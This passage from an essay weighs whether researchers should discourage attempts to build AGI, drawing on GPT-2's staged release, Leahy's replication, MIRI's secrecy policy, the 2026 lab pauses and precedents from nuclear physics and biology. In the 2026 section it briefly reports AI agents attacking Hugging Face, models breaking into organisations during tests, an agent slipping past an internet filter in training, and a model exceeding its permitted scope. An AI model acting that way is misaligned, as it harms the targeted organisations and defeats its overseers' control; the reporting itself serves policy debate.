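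The argument about power, like the argument about danger, needs premise 4, that an independent attempt has a real chance of success. A hobbyist who can't build AGI can't break anyone's monopoly on it, so discouraging him doesn't change who holds power. OpenAI became a rival to Google, but not as a small outsider. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Sutskever guessed that summer that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Ordinary people get more protection from being able to run a good model that no company can take away, and they can have that without hobbyists attempting AGI.

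### Who stops when asked?

Altman had another reason for starting OpenAI. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

Disapproval deters people who care about the danger or about their colleagues' opinion, so it removes the most careful builders and leaves the work to less careful ones. It would have little effect on intelligence agencies and armies, which don't depend on other researchers' approval.

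If disapproval persuades careful groups to stop while careless ones continue, whether this makes things worse depends on what happens after somebody succeeds. Suppose two careful groups and two careless ones are all equally likely to finish first, and the winner's system prevents anyone else from building another. A careful group's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless group's has a 50% chance. The overall risk is 30%. If both careful groups stop, it rises to 50%, so disapproval makes things worse in this case.

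Now suppose that nobody can prevent the others from finishing, and that each system is a separate danger. With all four groups the risk is

1 − 0.9² × 0.5² ≈ 80%,

and with only the two careless ones it is 75%. Here the careful groups were adding to the danger, though not by much, and it was right to ask them to stop.

The argument also fails if the careless groups depend on the careful ones. Dr. Amoral may need Dr. Good's published research, or her best students. If she stops, he will take longer, and other people can use the time to make his system safer. In the race with one winner, the delay would have to reduce the risk of a careless group's system from 50% to below 30% for the warning to do any good. A short delay is unlikely to reduce the risk that much, but it might be possible if most of the field's talented researchers refused to work for careless companies.

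Some forms of discouragement deter careless builders better than others. An appeal to conscience is the most likely to stop only the careful ones, since anyone can ignore it without penalty. Refusing to work for builders or fund them also affects the careless ones, because they need staff and money. A law that limits access to chips depends even less on the builder's conscience, though it can still miss people who work in secret or in another country.

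OpenAI's early history suggests that the selection argument is hard to use well. Its founders wanted a more trustworthy developer than Google to reach AGI first, but within a few years they no longer trusted one another. Futurism quotes an email to Musk in which Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Musk would keep absolute control of the company. Google's AI laboratory did not stop, so OpenAI became an additional competitor. Altman's argument required him to know that his group would be safer than Google's, and even its own members came to doubt that.

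The selection argument barely applies to hobbyists. If a hobbyist has no chance of finishing before a careless company, his quitting doesn't help that company win. The argument does apply to perhaps a few dozen people who could lead a serious project, but they are also the people whose mistakes would matter most.

### What outsiders find

Bostrom gives a good reason to want outsiders to examine AI systems. Developers get regular feedback on what their systems can do, so they can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Outside criticism should therefore help safety research more than capabilities research. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, since it benefits the whole public, while a company's own staff profit from making the system more capable.

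The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a recent example. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood explained the agents' motives differently than OpenAI did, and the two explanations call for different remedies. But the outside investigators could examine the attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it without asking the developer's permission. Chen and colleagues retrained models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI hundreds of times. Customers who can only send questions to a closed model couldn't have done that. But outsiders with the weights can also make a model more capable or remove its safeguards. Bostrom adds that if a developer is exceptionally careful, opening the project may bring in people less careful than its own staff.

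A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights can ask how much harm the release would add. This marginal-risk test compares what people could do with the new model to what they can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models, given the defences already in place. Suppose a gang has a 1% chance of breaking into a hospital's computers with its current tools, and would have a 1.2% chance with the new model. The release would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk. If the hospital can use the model to find and repair its weaknesses first, the release might reduce the risk.

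The test is sensible, but a company can pass it repeatedly and still do a lot of damage. If ten releases each add 0.2 percentage points to the gang's chances, the total rises from 1% to 3%, yet no single release looks serious because each is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier ones. A regulator would need to compare each new model with the models available on a fixed earlier date as well as with last month's.

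Recent evidence shows that open models are at most about a year behind the best closed ones, so publishing the weights of a leading closed model would mainly give everyone its abilities some months early. Publishing a model that only matched existing open ones would add very little. Still, a few months can matter a great deal to a hospital that is trying to repair its software.

Evidence about the harm itself is much weaker. CSET lists as unanswered whether open models help people with bad intentions, and for what purposes. The marginal-risk test also works better for misuse than for misalignment. Investigators can compare a criminal's success with and without a model, but if no existing system is capable enough to escape its owner's control, they have nothing to compare the first such system with. Nearly all of the risk from an AGI would be marginal, meaning that existing technology doesn't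 already pose it.

### What people can do without attempting AGI

When Goertzel wrote in 2010, somebody had to build an early general system before anyone could study one. That is no longer true, because companies sell AI assistants for scientists, and a student can download a model that produces deceptive, flattering and made-up answers, and try to correct it. The Anthropic experiment used small models, public tests and publicly available AI agents. A community could discourage every attempt at AGI from today and still do that work, as well as look for faults in models, run them privately and adapt them for particular jobs.

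Only a few of the benefits require somebody to attempt AGI. Some faults may appear only in systems that can work alone for weeks, so nobody can study them until such a system exists. Breaking a monopoly on AGI requires a second AGI, and a careful group can beat a careless one to AGI only by building it. All of these benefits come from projects with a serious chance of success, so discouraging hobbyists from attempting AGI would sacrifice almost none of them. Discouraging the leading laboratories would sacrifice more, and only the size of the danger could justify it.

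A norm that exempted existing models would still leave some hard cases. Anthropic published the software that ran its agents so that others could use it to make their own models safer. If someone replaced the honesty tests with programming tests, the same agents would be doing capabilities research, much as Karpathy's do. The community would have to judge such a project by what it was trying to improve and how capable the model already was. The agents are themselves a product of capabilities research. If the companies had stopped that research in 2020, safety researchers would not have Claude Opus 4.8 to help them, but they would also have far less to fear from AI.

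The hardest case is the researcher who tests new learning algorithms on toy models. He isn't modifying anyone's existing system, and he may not think of himself as building AGI at all. Most of this work is harmless, and some of it is good science that would be lost if everyone in the field stopped. But if Byrnes is right, one of these researchers will eventually find the method that makes AGI cheap to build, and a norm that covered only people who say they are building AGI would not apply to him.

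## How have AI researchers tried to discourage one another, and did it work?

AI researchers have often asked one another to hold back, usually without any law requiring it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, a language model that a student can now train for about the price of a textbook. Several other groups were able to copy the model, and some explained publicly why they did or didn't publish.

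### OpenAI withholds a model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release this version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

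*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the feared applications as fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abuse on social media. These are all misuse rather than misalignment.

OpenAI published the model in stages. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, and studied how people used them between releases. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but expected few to manage this at first.

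According to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), most academic language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. They said that the model was only a bigger version of an earlier one, and that OpenAI wanted to get into the news. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) describes the same theory, that journalists would give the work more coverage if they could present it as dangerous. OpenAI did get the coverage, but it also spent nine months on the staged release and negotiated legal agreements with outside groups, including a centre that studies terrorism. That effort suggests the decision was more than a publicity stunt.

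Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, tried to estimate how long withholding GPT-2 would delay a copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight chips in a month, and GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that a copy would need 80 chips for a month. Renting ten eight-chip servers for that month, at $7.34 an hour each, would cost about $53,000. He allowed roughly double that for mistakes. A copy would therefore probably take at least a couple of months to appear, and after that any government planning a disinformation campaign could afford one, but small groups that wanted to study or resist such campaigns could not. Howard thought both releasing and withholding the model would have bad results, and wrote that he didn't know which was right.

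Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, wanted OpenAI to publish. In The Gradient's *OpenAI* (2019), he divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as the atomic bomb, and deceptive ones, such as software for altering photographs. He argued that restriction is society's only defence against the first kind, but that the second kind loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised that photographs could be altered, whereas most people today have heard of Photoshop.

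Zhang's distinction explains why someone could support secrecy about bombs and oppose it for GPT-2. But knowing about a deception doesn't always defeat it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* gives the example of fake posts in favour of ending the American net neutrality rules. They were easy to spot because they all followed nearly the same format, but a language model could have written each one differently. A reader who knows some posts are fake still can't tell how many real people hold the opinion.

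Zhang also doubted that refusing to publish could work by itself. He expected others to repeat any discovery within years, if not months, unless some outside force stopped the research.

### Two copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, did it in about four months. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says he kept asking a Google programme for researchers for more computing power and, to his surprise, usually got it. Google eventually lent him a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used, and he trained the model on it for about a week. He estimated that the project took 200 hours of his time and €600–800 of his own money for cloud services.

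In June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He wrote a long defence of this plan and asked people to argue with him. OpenAI contacted him almost at once, and three of its staff talked to him for an hour. He found them friendly and learned more about the possible dangers, but he still planned to publish.

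Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI. The argument that persuaded him was that someday a researcher would make something truly dangerous, and by then the field would need an accepted habit of taking safety concerns seriously. If people ridiculed or overrode anyone who delayed a release, researchers would learn never to delay. Leahy still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but six days after his announcement he said he would keep his copy private.

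The copy turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so higher scores are worse. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. On another the scores were 18.67 and 43.79. Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

He thought he could easily fix the faults, and that someone else could save computing time by starting from his model. He decided not to try, partly because publishing the model would have undermined his message.

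Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite choice. In *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, they explain that they had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most tests. They published it between OpenAI's August release and its final one.

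They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and they had shown that it wasn't. They also thought that such models were the best tools for detecting text written by other models, so defenders needed them too. They had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. Nobody can know whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds, but a community that relies on persuasion has to reply to people who contact it.

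Google's programme supported both copies, so the students may have been the wrong people to persuade. If Google had asked each applicant what they planned to publish, it could have delayed both projects without having to persuade anyone. Such checks work only while builders need a large donor, and many companies could have paid the $50,000 cost of a copy themselves.

### What the delay achieved

OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. It reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions, though it accepted that it couldn't know of every threat. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each model out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release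 the full model. Other partners had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on.

Leahy's admirers saw his decision as a victory for cooperation. He could have overruled OpenAI on his own, but chose not to after hearing the arguments. Sceptics called it a symbolic gesture, because his model was too weak to matter, and some suspected that the attention of well-known researchers had flattered him. Flattery seems an unlikely explanation, since his plan did not change after an hour at OpenAI, the most famous of the places he dealt with. But the sceptics are right about the model. He gave up very little by keeping a bad copy private, so his decision is weak evidence that he would have held back a good one.

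The behaviour of groups that got less attention is better evidence for a norm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Grover's makers held back their larger versions, and Hugging Face decided not to release a large model of its own. These groups may not all have been following OpenAI's example, since some of the models were commercial secrets that their owners might never have published anyway.

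A single publication still ended the arrangement, as we would predict when any group can act alone. By November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because a determined group could copy the results whatever OpenAI did. The refusal kept a full-size copy from the public for about six months and produced some useful research. It is impossible to say whether it prevented any harm, since the harm people expected didn't visibly follow when the model came out.

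GPT-2 is a poor test of how restraint would work with AGI. The researchers who held back gave up a little prestige, and those who published did no obvious damage. A builder who held back from AGI would give up enormous wealth, and a single publication might be irreversible.

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 decision and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. Willison quotes him comparing the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when. In *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark concludes that more people, including some with links to governments, should track what AI can do, because policy disputes so often depend on how fast particular abilities will arrive. Warning too early can also weaken later warnings, since people who remember that GPT-2 was once called too dangerous to publish have a reason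 to dismiss the next one.

Later attempts at staged release also depended on keeping the model secure. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

### Leahy changes course twice

Leahy's restraint did not last long either. In 2020, after OpenAI described its much larger GPT-3, he suggested on a chat server that it would be fun to build a model like it. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, he calls the result "a fun hobby project of just some bored hackers". The project became EleutherAI, a research group that published its own large language models.

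EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that keeping such models from selected people is infeasible and that attempts to limit their availability are "a misguided attempt at security". It refers readers to Leahy's writing on the subject. Leahy, who as a student had deferred to OpenAI over GPT-2 to support a habit of restraint, was soon helping to reproduce the next model that OpenAI withheld.

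Leahy then moved a long way in the other direction. He founded Conjecture, a company that works on making AI safe, and in the podcast episode *EP 6* he and Nate Soares argue for a global halt to the race to build superintelligence. He seems to have been sincere each time. His career suggests that a promise made in one conversation does little to restrain someone whose opinions are still changing. It also suggests that treating careless people as enemies would be a mistake, because they can become allies later.

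### Keeping research private

OpenAI withheld a finished model, but other organisations have tried to withhold ideas, which are easier to copy and harder to take back. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it decided that a particular result was worth publishing. Its researchers were working on AI safety, but they feared that a real insight into how minds work would also help people build AGI sooner.

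Conjecture published a similar policy in 2022. It divided information into secret, private and public, and staff could share a secret only with named individuals. Conjecture wanted to stop ideas that might speed up AGI from spreading, even inside the company.

These policies apply only to the researchers who adopt them, so they are easy to start. Their effect is nearly impossible to measure. If MIRI had discovered something dangerous in 2019 and kept quiet, the world would look the same as if it had discovered nothing. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that the research was going too slowly and had started looking for other approaches, which makes it less likely that secrecy prevented much. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic asked it to account for its past work, including this policy. A staff member replied that MIRI was about to try things it had never tried before,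 so its history was a poor guide.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for safety. Outsiders can't correct mistakes in work they haven't seen, and a young researcher can't easily get another job if she isn't allowed to show anyone her last five years of results. If one of Byrnes's toy-model researchers found a cheap method of building AGI, a secrecy policy would matter most for that group, but they are the least likely to have such a policy because most of them don't think their work is dangerous.

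### Jobs, appeals and stigma

Another approach is to discourage people from working on AI capabilities at all. 80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice, has warned readers for years that such jobs can do harm. It has also recommended safety jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. In 2022 it asked people who knew the field whether someone who wanted to reduce AI risk should take a job that advanced AI capabilities, and it published their conflicting answers.

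When a researcher refuses a job, the company loses only the difference between her work and that of whoever it hires instead. If its second choice is 95% as productive, it loses 5% of one researcher's output. It loses more if she is exceptional, or if so many people refuse that it runs out of good candidates. No one has shown that refusals have caused such a shortage. Investors still fund the leading laboratories, which are still growing, and resignations in protest, such as Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, are still unusual enough to make the news.

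Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AGI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without much thought. She wanted them to stop advancing AI themselves and to try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same. Many of her readers believed an arms race made this hopeless. Grace replied that the winner of an arms race gains something, but if whoever builds AGI first probably dies along with everyone else, nobody has a selfish reason to hurry. In that case, she argued, the task is to convince people of the danger.

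Her reasoning is sound if builders share her view of the risk. But it doesn't refute Shane Legg's argument for racing, because a group that thinks it is much safer than its rivals can still believe it gains by finishing first.

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including some of the best-known AI researchers. The letter may have changed public debate, but it failed to get any large laboratory to announce a pause. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

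Some campaigners have concluded that polite requests are too weak, and that building AGI should be shameful. They reason that outsiders can't take away an AI researcher's salary or shares, but can lower the job's social status. They disagree about whom to shame. One view is that stigma should fall only on people responsible for building AGI, because the wider group associated with AI includes makers of self-driving cars and people trying to prevent a catastrophe. A broad stigma would punish many innocent people and give them a good reason to stop listening to the campaigners.

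There is little evidence about how stigma affects AGI builders. The comparison with the Holocaust did not make Ben Goertzel stop, but that is only one case.

### Warnings that attracted builders

The strongest evidence against discouragement comes from people who support it. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that some effects of their institute's work now fill them with "ambivalence or regret". The institute introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, to their first major funder at a conference it organised. They also report that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, including Altman, and with playing a critical part in the founding of OpenAI.

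The funder was Peter Thiel. According to *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), Yudkowsky profoundly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, and Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman. The reviewer agrees with most of the book but thinks the institute's efforts "backfired spectacularly".

A warning about AGI can encourage someone to build it, because it contains two claims, that AGI would be extremely powerful and that building it would be a disaster. An ambitious listener can accept the first and reject the second, or accept both and decide to build it before someone worse does. Howard made a similar point about GPT-2, that the hard part of a new technology is often showing that it can be done. Nobody had shown that AGI could be built, but Yudkowsky was one of the few people who took it seriously when most academics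 did not.

The history is less clear than the slogan "the warnings created the companies" suggests. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* notes that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. But a comment on that piece points out that Yudkowsky didn't yet believe in the danger and was still trying to bring the Singularity about, so Legg heard enthusiasm rather than a warning. The introduction to Thiel was a favour at a conference, and the institute could have issued all the same warnings without making it.

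We also can't tell what would have happened otherwise. Hassabis and Legg were talented and determined, and might have found another investor a year or two later. Altman's remark about OpenAI is a founder's claim about his own motives. In his 2015 emails, he gave another motive, to stop Google from building AGI first.

Even so, this evidence of backfiring is stronger than any evidence that discouragement worked. Two of the companies most likely to build AGI were helped by the people most opposed to anyone building it. Discouragement is most likely to backfire with the few people whose decisions matter. A hobbyist who becomes excited about AGI after reading that it could end the world will almost certainly get nowhere, but the warnings also reached Hassabis, Legg and Altman, who could raise the money.

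MIRI has since changed its audience and no longer relies on builders to restrain themselves. According to its *Mission and Strategy Update*, it began working in 2023 towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. It expanded its communications team the next year, and in 2025, according to its own timeline, it drafted an agreement and published the book.

### The pauses of 2026

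AI developers restrained themselves for a while in 2026, though mostly because of their own accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

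On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

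The part that Anthropic adopted on its own, admitting evaluators, is the least burdensome, because a company can do it and continue at full speed. A company that slows down by itself loses ground. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic would no longer promise to pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's essay is consistent with that policy, since he wants the competitors to slow down too.

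Later in September, one of OpenAI's agents got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had software tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not stayed reliably within its permitted scope in internal tests. By November the company was training its most advanced models again.

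These pauses went further than the GPT-2 delay, because OpenAI stopped some training rather than only postponing publication. They are also poor evidence that peer pressure works, since a few weeks of embarrassing incidents had achieved more than years of appeals. Both companies had paused before Amodei's essay appeared, and OpenAI's September pause followed another failure of its own safeguards.

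None of this was aimed at amateurs. Amodei was writing about companies that can host a team of evaluators and agree on a pace with their rivals, and a person training a model at home can do neither. If a laboratory pauses, a hobbyist with eight chips may get a little closer to it, but not close enough to matter.

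## What happened when other sciences held back dangerous work?

Physicists and biologists have also asked one another to hold back, and their attempts lasted from a few weeks to several years. They directed nearly all of these requests at professional scientists, while amateur biologists wrote rules for themselves.

### Keeping fission secret

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing research on uranium. Their leader, Leo Szilard, was an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York who had been thinking for years about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom go on to split others. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction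 wouldn't work. They were right about the versions he had in mind then, but the discovery of uranium fission in late 1938 gave him a much better one.

Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction because he thought it unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

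On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. By Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to release neutrons when it split. Joliot didn't reply, and in March his group published its finding that uranium does release them.

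At Columbia, Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he let the majority decide and asked a journal to hold the group's papers back. Under Bostrom's principle of conformity, researchers should defer to the group in this way.

Szilard's friends then offered Joliot a more careful plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists and a second American group supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

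Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. If he held back and others didn't, he might lose the credit, and with it the money to work on nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would obey a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting. An American news agency had just reported, wrongly, that another group had published his discovery first, which made the Americans look unreliable. Weart thinks Joliot might have found a letter from Fermi or Bohr more plausible.

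A single refusal ended the first attempt at secrecy after a few weeks, and the Columbia group published its work. Joliot's group also published, with an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. That paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

American physicists succeeded a year later. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium, a material for bombs, because they saw no connection between their work and fission. Other scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated the sensitive ones privately and expected to publish them eventually with their original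 dates. Within a few weeks he had stopped the publication of all sensitive American work on fission, without government help.

Breit's plan resembled Szilard's, but by then German troops were overrunning France. One physicist told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also didn't need every laboratory to agree in advance, because a few editors handled nearly all important American physics papers.

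### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The Americans had already withheld Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments later in 1940 that it absorbs too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

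Other historians doubt this. Mark Walker has argued that German scientists learned that impurities could explain the bad result, and that the army decided sufficiently pure carbon would cost too much. By 1942 the army also expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war, so a correct measurement might have made little difference. Secrecy could not hide the basic idea. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

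The claim is plausible but depends on luck, because the Germans made the mistake themselves and secrecy only kept them from seeing a correction. Similar luck could matter if somebody finds the cheap route to AGI that Byrnes expects, since one number or hint might save other groups years of work.

The physicists held back papers but carried on with the research. Many wanted secrecy because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and some went on to build one. Their success is evidence that scientists can keep results from a rival, but only weak evidence that they can persuade one another not to build something.

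### Recombinant DNA

Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974. That July the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria altered this way might spread disease. Several of them worked in the field, so the pause would also delay their own research. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium, although many resented it.

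The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, until scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that they agreed to continue the research under stringent guidelines, which influenced the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH required stricter precautions for experiments that looked more dangerous. Its rules applied to researchers it funded, and companies followed them voluntarily.

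The fears now look exaggerated. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, came to regard it as a mistake. It is hard to believe that the precautions prevented accidents, because researchers did far more experiments under looser rules and still had no disaster.

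Berg still had good reason to ask. In 1974 nobody knew how dangerous the bacteria would be, and the field lost only seven months of some kinds of work. The pause was short because the biologists had a way to end it. They could keep dangerous material in secure laboratories and use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside, then learn from experiments that started small. AGI builders who proposed a similar pause would have to say what would end it, and they do not yet have an agreed method of containment.

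### Bird flu and horsepox

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their own experiments. Two groups funded by the NIH had found evidence that H5N1, a deadly bird flu, could be made more transmissible. The researchers extended the pause to about a year and then ended it themselves. The pause came after the discovery, so it could only delay further work.

The American government took over restricting dangerous biological research. Its latest policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaces frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. Under this policy, the United States Government (2026) refuses to fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*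 that the ban covers experiments like those that led to the 2012 pause.

Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposed project falls under the policy, and a review body may check up to a quarter of the negative declarations. If work turns out to be dangerous, the lead scientist has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report it can lose federal money for up to five years. This threat matters to a university laboratory, but a company with its own money can ignore it. The policy encourages but doesn't require institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, though refusing may hurt their chances of getting funding later.

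Microbiologists worry that the ban could end research that helps to detect and treat disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal, an official of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than risk losing that research. The same objection applies to discouraging AI research that could reveal how systems fail.

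The recreation of horsepox shows how a project can go ahead without breaking any pledge. In 2016, a small team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. A company that hoped to develop a vaccine supported the work, which the team published in 2018. Critics feared that the publication would help somebody recreate smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people before doctors eradicated it. Evans answered that scientists already knew this was possible and that governments needed to take the possibility seriously.

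This is very close to the unilateralist's curse. Most virologists who could have done the work hadn't, but their restraint didn't prevent it once Evans decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. He was a professional, and he had told advisers to the World Health Organization about the project before he published it. The new American policy bars federal money for recreating extinct agents, but it wouldn't have stopped a team in Canada with private funding.

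### Mirror life

Mirror life is the closest match to AGI, because scientists are asking one another not to build something that nobody has built. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but organisms almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it.

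In December 2024, 38 scientists called for nobody to create mirror life. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes their recommendation that research with this goal "not be permitted" and that funders refuse to support it, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists exempted mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful medicines.

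Several of the scientists had themselves had the long-term goal of building mirror bacteria, according to JCVI, a genetics institute. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was working on a mirror cell but gave it up after studying the risks, Common Dreams reports. According to Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, somebody at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy helped start the investigation by suggesting the topic, and from 2019 the foundation paid for biosecurity research that included mirror life.

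The request has been followed so far. Members of the group write in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have refused to support such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror organisms. But no binding global ban exists yet. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to start work on legislation and treaties now because these take so long.

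Nearly two years of restraint is encouraging, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to break it. Mirror life is relatively easy to give up because it would be expensive, is still far off and has little apparent use. The Congressional Research Service cites the scientists' estimate that creating it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage.

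The temptation to build mirror life could grow. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the scientists who warned against it, imagines a future drug company that promises its mirror organism is safe because it can't escape. An AI company could make the same promise about AGI, and some people would believe it. In the same article, the geneticist George Church says that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start building mirror life from published work, but most experts cited there think it is ten to thirty years away.

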